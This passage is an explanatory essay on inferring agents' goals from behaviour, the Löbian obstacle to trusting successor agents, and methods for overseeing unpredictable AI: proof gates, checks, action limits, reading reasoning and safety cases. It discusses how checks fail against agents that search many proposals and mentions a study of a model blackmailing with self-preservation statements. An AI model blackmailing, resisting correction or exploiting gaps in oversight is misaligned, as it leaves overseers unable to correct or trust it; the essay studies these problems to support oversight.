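Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved how serious this problem is in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2017), one of the impossibility results that Yampolskiy cites. They describe an agent by a goal *R* and a planner *p*, a process that turns any goal into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour *π*, and wants to recover both parts from

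*p*(*R*) = *π*.

An observer can't work out an agent's goal from its behaviour alone, because many pairs of a goal and a planner (the process that picks the agent's actions) produce the same behaviour. Suppose an agent always takes an apple instead of a pear. It may want apples and choose well, want pears and always choose the worst option for its goal, or want nothing and take apples automatically. Any goal fits any behaviour if one pairs it with a planner that ignores the goal and produces that behaviour.

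More observations don't help. The result holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer also can't identify a person's desires by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour. Any pair of desires and mistakes that explains the behaviour contains enough information to produce it, so no pair can be much simpler than a description of the behaviour. But adding a few words to that description, such as "and the agent wants nothing", gives an absurd pair that is almost as simple as any explanation can be. The true account may well be more complicated, because it has to separate the person's desires from their mistakes, which the absurd pairs don't do.

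All pairs of goal and planner that fit the complete behaviour predict the same actions for the present agent, but they give different predictions for what it would do if it planned better. The agent that wants apples would get more apples, while the one that wants pears and chooses badly would switch to pears. To predict a more capable successor's actions from its goal, an observer therefore needs to know which pair is right.

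### A better option passed over

Suppose a purchasing program must buy a machine part. Supplier A charges £100 and delivers tomorrow. Supplier B charges £90 and delivers in a week. The program looks at A first and buys from it. Its only goal may be fast delivery, or its only goal may be a low price and it stopped searching before looking at B. An observer initially considers these explanations equally likely.

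If she knows that the program always checks both suppliers, the purchase settles the question. A program that wanted the lowest price would have chosen B. But if a price-seeking program would go on to check B only with probability *q*, then after the purchase she should believe that the program wants speed with probability

1 / (2 − *q*).

This is 1 if the program always checks B, 2/3 if it checks it half the time, and 1/2 if it never does, in which case she has learned nothing about the goal.

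When an agent directs its own reasoning, *q* depends on things the observer may not be able to see. Suppose that, before looking, the program assigns probability 1/4 to B charging £90 and 3/4 to B charging £105. Looking would save it £10 a quarter of the time, or £2.50 on average. If it treats the cost of another check as £3, it should stop, and it then misses the cheaper part even though its goal is a low price and its reasoning is sound. If it treats the cost as £2, it looks and buys from B. To interpret the purchase, the observer has to know what the program found first, what it expected B to charge, and what cost it assigned to another check.

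Observing more purchases may not reveal what the program wants. If the program decides independently each time whether to check B, and checks half the time, three purchases from A raise the probability that it wants speed to 8/9. But if it follows a fixed control rule and always sees the same first offer, it will stop at the same point every time, and a hundred identical purchases would be no more informative than one. Low error-incoherence therefore can't distinguish a consistent goal from a consistent habit of stopping early.

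The observer can learn more from an experiment in which she shows the program both prices at the start, so that it no longer has to decide whether to look. If it now buys from B, she can conclude that it wanted a low price and hadn't known about the offer. If it still buys from A, she can conclude that it wants speed.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to this experiment. The purchases don't rule out that the program always wanted speed and that displaying B's price makes it choose badly. Hardly anyone would believe this, because people already have a view about how information affects reasoning.

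A record of the computations would show whether the program looked at B. Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns only behaviour, so it does not cover this evidence. However, the observer still needs a theory of which parts of the program represent its goals and which represent its beliefs.

### Inferring goals while allowing for limited planning

Researchers avoid the ambiguity by assuming that the agent plans in a particular way. They list possible goals and possible limits on the agent's planning, simulate what the agent would do under each combination, and give more probability to combinations that match its actual actions. A mistake then needn't be strong evidence against a goal if an agent with that goal and a short planning horizon would probably have made it.

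Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2020) used this approach in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. Their simulated agents plan a little, act, and plan again, so they can go the wrong way and turn back. The method updates its estimates after each action. It inferred goals accurately even from runs with failures and backtracking, and did better than standard methods that don't model planning this way.

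In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) jointly estimate an agent's goal and how much computation it uses. They tested the method on routes, what people say to each other and human chess games. It predicted behaviour at least as well as the usual approach, which treats mistakes as random departures from good choices. In chess, the estimated amount of computation was related to the players' skill, which suggests that the estimates reflect something real about the players' thinking.

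These methods work only as well as their assumptions about planning. If an agent stops thinking for a reason that the model doesn't include, the observer may mistake a limit on its reasoning for a preference. She must also be able to simulate how an agent with each possible goal would plan. This is feasible when the agent is a person walking through a maze, but often not when it is more capable than she is. When she can't, she may still be able to test whether the agent's past actions served a proposed goal, since checking that a plan worked is often easier than finding it.

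## Approving and overseeing an agent whose actions cannot be foreseen

Deep Blue's programmers let it play Kasparov without knowing what moves it would make, because they knew it was searching for ways to win. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* uses this example to introduce the general problem of reasoning about an agent whose exact actions one can't predict. Such reasoning is called Vingean reflection, and the agent is often much like oneself.

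An AI system that builds its own successor faces this problem too. In the abstract of a 2015 technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reproduced in MIRI's *New report*, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares write that such a system has to reason abstractly about smarter successors, since Vinge's Principle rules out predicting their exact actions.

Many standard planning methods ignore this limit. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, give the example of backward induction, in which a planner works out what a later agent would do in each situation and then chooses accordingly. They also note that engineers might verify that a drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but that verifying an artificial general that has to run a whole war would be a different problem, because a general has far more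 freedom to devise unexpected strategies.

### A successor that acts only on proofs

An agent that can't list its successor's actions can still try to prove that whatever action the successor takes will serve the goal. It may be easy to prove that a chess program will make only legal moves, but it is much harder to prove that every move will be good.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies an agent whose design should make such a proof as easy as possible. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and an inventive component, the suggester, which its designers don't fully trust. To propose another action, the suggester must supply a formal proof that the action has at least as much expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action only if the proof is valid.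 Otherwise it takes the default. If everything the agent can prove is true, the action it takes always has at least as much expected utility as the default.

Now suppose the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a successor of the same design, whose default action is at least as good as the old one. To approve the replacement, the agent would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will take either its default action or an action that it has proved to be at least as good.
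2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. Therefore, the successor's action will be at least as good as its default.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's program. Step 2 is harder because the agent must vouch for proofs it can't check line by line, since they don't exist yet and concern situations the successor hasn't met.

### Löb's theorem

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to step 2. *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq* (Bailitis, Kirst and Forster) states it for formal systems at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. For any statement φ, such a system can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only if it can prove φ.

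To see why, suppose a system can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" for some statement φ. Logicians know how to construct a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then φ is true". The argument then has four steps:

1. If L is provable, the system can also prove that L is provable, because checking a proof is mechanical. Together with L, this gives a proof of φ. So if L is provable, φ is provable.
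2. The system can carry out step 1 itself. It can also prove that φ is true if φ is provable. So it can prove "if L is provable, then φ is true".
3. That sentence is L, so the system has proved L.
4. The system can now confirm that L is provable, and φ follows.

The argument works for any φ, including false ones. When φ is "0 = 1", the statement "if φ is provable, then φ is true" amounts to saying that the system contains no contradiction. A system that could prove this about itself could also prove that 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

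Fallenstein and Soares show that if an agent adopts step 2 as an axiom and uses the same formal system as its successor, it can prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default, including the disastrous ones. If it relies on ordinary set theory without the axiom, the argument for the successor fails, even if the successor is obviously safe. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. It arises even when an agent leaves its program unchanged, because in this model the agent is still choosing what will act next.

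### The button that nobody presses

The opposite danger is that an agent trusts its later self too easily. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that wants someone to press a certain button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or find a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. The button gets pressed in both cases, so it concludes that waiting is fine. But its later self reasons in the same way, so the agent never presses the button.

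In the procrastination paradox, an agent never presses a button because it always trusts its later self to press it. An agent that relies on ordinary set theory avoids the paradox because it can't prove that its later self is trustworthy, so it has to press the button now. A good fix for this limitation must let an agent approve a sound successor without letting it put things off forever.

### Repairs and their costs

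In the simplest repair, each successor uses a weaker system than its predecessor, so it can prove less. Let T₀ be ordinary set theory, let T₁ be T₀ with the extra assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent using T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, but after seven replacements the current agent uses T₀ and can't approve another by this method. Starting at a higher level only delays this. Even if the levels continue into the infinite, any descending sequence is finite.

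Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff looked for sequences of agents that don't run out. They described their work in a 2013 draft, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. "Tiling" agents approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Nik Weaver notes in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that the draft contains two ways to build an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and their power to prove things never falls below a set level.

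Both constructions have odd side effects. In one, the agents conclude that a stronger mathematical theory contains a contradiction, although mathematicians have good reason to think it doesn't. In the other, an agent trusts its successor only while an unknown number is above zero, and the number falls by one with each generation. People outside the system know the number can be as large as they like, but it isn't clear how an agent would interpret it.

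Fallenstein later found an endless sequence of systems without false theorems, in which each system can trust the next about claims that, if false, would fail at some definite time. "The AI never destroys the world" is such a claim, because if it is false, the AI destroys the world at a particular moment. "Somebody will eventually press the button" is not, because no finite wait could refute it. Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent can also put a claim about its total reward into the required form if later rewards count for less and it can compute all the quantities involved, but the method doesn't cover every goal.

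Weaver suggests another solution, in which the second agent may think but not act. It would serve as an assistant, proving theorems for the first agent. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean forbidding it to rewrite certain parts of its own program. The drawback is that people often want a successor precisely so that it can act.

One can also change the logic. Standard models of knowledge assume that an agent can combine the things it knows, knows that it knows them, and knows whatever is provable. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that these assumptions lead to Löb's theorem once an agent can form sentences about its own knowledge, and that several widely used models are therefore inconsistent. It proposes two logics that avoid the problem, but both give up part of the standard picture of a rational agent.

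The difficulty also arises when an agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes a probabilistic approach by Paul Christiano, but Fallenstein and Soares report that a system of this kind fell into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

A more recent idea is to give up certainty. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) discusses estimators, procedures that make a best guess about a quantity and revise it when they receive new arguments. If an estimator trusts its own reasoning and is shown that a good argument for a higher estimate exists, it should raise its estimate immediately, even without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule this out, because the estimator can revise its guess again later. So far, this is only a plausible suggestion.

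### Trusting one's later thoughts

An agent can face this problem without building anything. Arbital points out that a chess player who decides to think for another minute is relying on conclusions she can't yet state. If she believed her later thoughts would be aimed at losing the game, she would stop thinking and move.

Demski describes this kind of reliance with the notion of endorsement. Alice endorses Bob's beliefs about a question if, on learning what Bob believes, she would adopt the same belief. In symbols, for a statement *X* and any probability *p*,

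*P*_Alice(*X* | *P*_Bob(*X*) = *p*) = *p*.

If Bob has seen how a coin landed and Alice hasn't, she can endorse his belief about the coin without knowing what he believes. She only needs to think that she couldn't improve on his probability with what she knows, not that he is infallible. An agent can endorse its own later beliefs in the same way.

In the earlier chess example, the pawn move had a 60 per cent chance of winning. The bishop move was estimated at 55 per cent, and analysis had a 1/4 chance of raising that estimate to 70 and a 3/4 chance of lowering it to 50. The analysis was worth a minute only if the player would accept its result.

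Suppose instead she knows that her analyses tend to be too extreme. When she arrives at 70 per cent, the move really wins 58 per cent of the time, and when she arrives at 50, it wins 54. Her present estimate of 55 is still right, since 1/4 × 58 + 3/4 × 54 = 55. But if she forgets about this bias during the game, she will respond to a result of 70 by switching to a move that is two points worse than the pawn move. The analysis then loses her half a point on average, plus the point for the minute, so she should move at once.

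Endorsing someone's choices also requires specifying a goal. Alice may endorse a skilled burglar's choices as the best way into a house, and she would copy them if she wanted to get in, but she doesn't want anyone to burgle the house. An overseer likewise needs confidence in both an agent's reasoning and its goal, and she often can't infer the goal from the agent's behaviour.

A ranking of advisers by endorsement can go in a circle, because trust in an adviser depends on what else one has heard. Suppose that Yvonne reports a hidden coin correctly three times in four, Zoe does so 99 times in 100, and Xavier reports only whether Zoe has made a mistake. Someone who hears Xavier and Yvonne should follow Yvonne, and someone who hears Yvonne and Zoe should follow Zoe. But someone who hears Zoe and Xavier should reverse Zoe's answer whenever Xavier reports a mistake.

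Logical induction gives a more positive result about self-trust. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed it in 2016 as a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Roughly, the probabilities must be good enough that no easily computed betting strategy can make unlimited money from them at limited risk. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, in the long run, such a reasoner trusts its later beliefs. If it assumes that it will later give a claim a probability above 90 per cent, then under that assumption it now gives the claim a probability of about 90 per cent or more.

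This guarantee establishes nothing definite about the short run. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes that the early beliefs of such a reasoner can be almost anything, because it hasn't yet had time to think.

### When an agent would leave itself alone

Demski and colleagues define an agent as trusting its later self if it wouldn't want to modify that self, given the chance. They studied agents that follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it would be in.

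If such an agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its results depend only on what it does and not on how it thinks. This is because it could already have chosen any behaviour that a modification would produce. But an agent that has already chosen every action has nothing left to predict, so it does not need Vingean reflection, and the result does not explain how such reflection could work.

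A more realistic agent chooses one action at a time, and may then have good reason to distrust itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between, and is told each time which press it is making. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other press is probably red, it will press red and may end up with $5, when binding itself to green would have earned it $10.

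Demski and colleagues proved that an agent of this kind won't prefer to modify itself if it faces no such coordination problems and meets several other conditions. It must know that its later choices will follow its decision rule, but it needn't know what they will be. Each modification may change only one later choice. The agent must also value its later choice, whatever that turns out to be, at least as highly as the best option it could name. Demski and colleagues admit that this last assumption is strong. They compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move, and say it comes close to violating Vinge's Principle.

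None of this work yet shows engineers how to build a trustworthy system. Demski and colleagues present their theorems as sketches and hope that later versions will also apply to trust between people and AI systems. A person has to decide when to rely on a system's decisions, and a system should be content to let people correct it or switch it off.

### Requiring proofs with changes

A human overseer has an advantage over an agent that must approve its successor once and for all, because she can stay involved. If she can't safely run a copy of an agent in advance to predict its actions, she can still examine them as they happen.

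*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes a strict form of this for programs that modify themselves. A proposer, which may be a person or a language model, suggests a change and supplies evidence that it is acceptable. A small, trusted program called a gate checks the evidence and admits or rejects the change. Nobody has to trust the proposer or foresee what it will suggest.

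In Amin's main example, the program is an interpreter, which runs other programs, and the evidence is a proof that a computer can check. The gate admits only changes that preserve what the interpreter could already do. One acceptable change gives a meaning to expressions that begin with a number, so that "2 3 4" evaluates to 24, the product of the three numbers, and leaves ordinary addition as it was. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no valid proof exists that it preserves existing behaviour.

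The gate can work despite Löb's theorem because it checks each proof when it arrives and doesn't have to guarantee future proofs in advance. The theorem can become an obstacle again if the agent tries to change the gate itself. Amin allows such changes only through another gate one level up, and lists the theory of this repeated self-modification as an open question.

A proof also covers only the property that people have written down. The gate in this example would admit a useless change as long as existing programs still ran correctly. Unlike "preserves the meaning of old programs," the property "doesn't harm the company's customers" has no exact definition. To prove it, an overseer would first need an accurate formal description of the customers and everything that could happen to them.

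### Checking a proposal or a result

Most actions don't come with proofs, but an overseer may still be able to judge them. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. When answers are this much easier to check than to find, the overseer can make full use of an agent that is better than she is at finding them, without predicting any of them.

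A weak chess player overseeing a champion may not be able to tell whether giving up a queen is brilliant or a blunder. If she approves only the moves that look best to her, the champion will play no better than she does, but if she approves moves she doesn't understand, she isn't really checking them. An eleventh-century householder would have the same problem judging an air conditioner from a drawing.

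An overseer who can't foresee an agent's actions could wait and judge the result, since even a weak chess player can recognise checkmate. This fails if the result takes too long to appear or is hard to judge. An agent might recommend an economic policy whose effects take ten years to show, and economists might still disagree about them. Waiting also fails if the harm comes before the check, as when an overseer reads an agent's emails at the end of the day, after harmful ones have already been sent.

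A check becomes less reliable when an agent searches for proposals that will pass it. Suppose a check wrongly passes one bad proposal in a thousand. That may be acceptable if the overseer sees a single bad proposal. But if an agent generates a thousand bad proposals and the check's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The error rate measured on ordinary proposals can therefore be a poor guide to how well the check will work against an agent that tries many options.

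An overseer can monitor the agent's run between approving its plan and inspecting the result. Gill and colleagues' method, for example, detects likely failures from the agent's actions, but it can't help when the agent attempts something new.

### Limiting what an agent can affect

An overseer can sometimes limit the consequences of an agent's actions without knowing what the agent will do. Suppose a purchasing program can place at most twenty orders a day, each for no more than £100, and someone reviews the orders every evening. As long as people enforce these limits, the program can't spend more than £2,000 before the day's review, whatever it buys.

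The limit covers only the kind of harm the overseer had in mind. A cheap order of the wrong chemical could do far more than £100 of damage. She also has to know every way the agent can affect its surroundings, and people tend to think only of the intended ones. Soares and Fallenstein recall a 2002 experiment in which a program that used simulated evolution had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Its design instead used tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant wouldn't have revealed this solution.

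Tighter limits usually make an agent less useful. Weaver's assistant, which thinks but never acts, can still answer questions. But its answers affect the world if people act on them, as the advice of Vinge's prisoner would, so an overseer who limits an agent to giving advice still has to judge the advice.

Soares and Fallenstein expect it may be very hard to restrict the actions of an agent far more intelligent than people. They would prefer agents that have no incentive to resist correction. A small version of this problem is to design preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press. In 2014 they reported that nobody had yet found a satisfactory formal definition of an agent that accepts correction.

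### Reading an agent's reasoning

Overseers of a language model that reasons in text can read a draft of its thinking in ordinary words, which Deep Blue's programmers could not do with their program. If a model writes down a harmful plan before carrying it out, someone who reads the plan in time can intervene even if they did not foresee it.

An agent's written reasoning is informative, but a reader may understand every sentence and still be wrong about which ones affected the decision. In Macar and colleagues' blackmail study, the model's statements about preserving itself hardly affected its decision, although a reader might naturally have taken them for the motive.

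The text may also omit some of what influenced the model, since much of the computation takes place in numbers inside the network. Gill and colleagues found that for some purposes a record of the agent's actions is enough without the reasoning.

Length is another obstacle. Fan and colleagues let a model write up to about 30,000 words on a single question (at about three quarters of a word per token), which would take a person around two hours to read. An overseer who has to approve many actions a day can't read that much about each one. She can ask another model to read it for her, but then she has to decide how far to trust that model.

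An overseer may be unable to evaluate an agent's reasoning even when it is short and honest. A chess champion could explain a queen sacrifice by listing the lines of play that justify it, but a weak player might be unable to tell whether the list is complete. Reading the reasoning works best for catching simple warning signs, such as a stated intention to do something forbidden, and worst for catching subtle but dangerous mistakes.

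### Safety cases

Overseers usually have to combine these methods. In industries such as nuclear power, engineers explain how their precautions fit together by writing a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some AI developers have begun to write similar arguments about their models.

A safety case for an unpredictable agent has to cover whatever the agent might do, like the proof that Fallenstein and Soares wanted for a successor, but it relies mostly on evidence instead of proof. The case for the purchasing program might include the claims that the program can't exceed its spending limit, that the supplier sells nothing dangerous, and that the reviewer will notice a bad order the same evening. Engineers can test the spending limit, inspect the supplier's catalogue, and plant bad orders to measure how often the reviewer misses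 them.

Confidence in the argument should depend on how its parts combine. If it needs three independent claims to be true and each has a 95 per cent chance, the whole argument has only about an 86 per cent chance of holding. If any one of three independent safeguards could prevent the harm, and each fails 5 per cent of the time, all three fail together only once in 8,000 cases. But safeguards are often not independent. A single mistaken belief about what the agent wants could lead its overseers to set the wrong limits, look for the wrong signs in its reasoning and approve the wrong proposals.

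Test results alone can't support the whole argument, because a capable agent may do something in use that it never did in testing. Soares and Fallenstein argue that people also need to understand exactly what problem a system is meant to solve and why it should be expected to solve it. They compare this to computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a chess-playing machine must be a fraud, because a machine's steps follow necessarily from one another and chess moves do not. Claude Shannon's description of chess as a search through a tree of possible moves, published in 1950, showed how a mechanical procedure could choose moves. It also let programmers explain, without listing a chess program's moves, why it should play well.

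No comparable account exists for today's language models, so a safety case for one depends more heavily on tests and outside limits. The safety case applies only to a particular model in particular conditions, so if the developers retrain the model or connect it to new tools, they have to check again which of their claims still hold.
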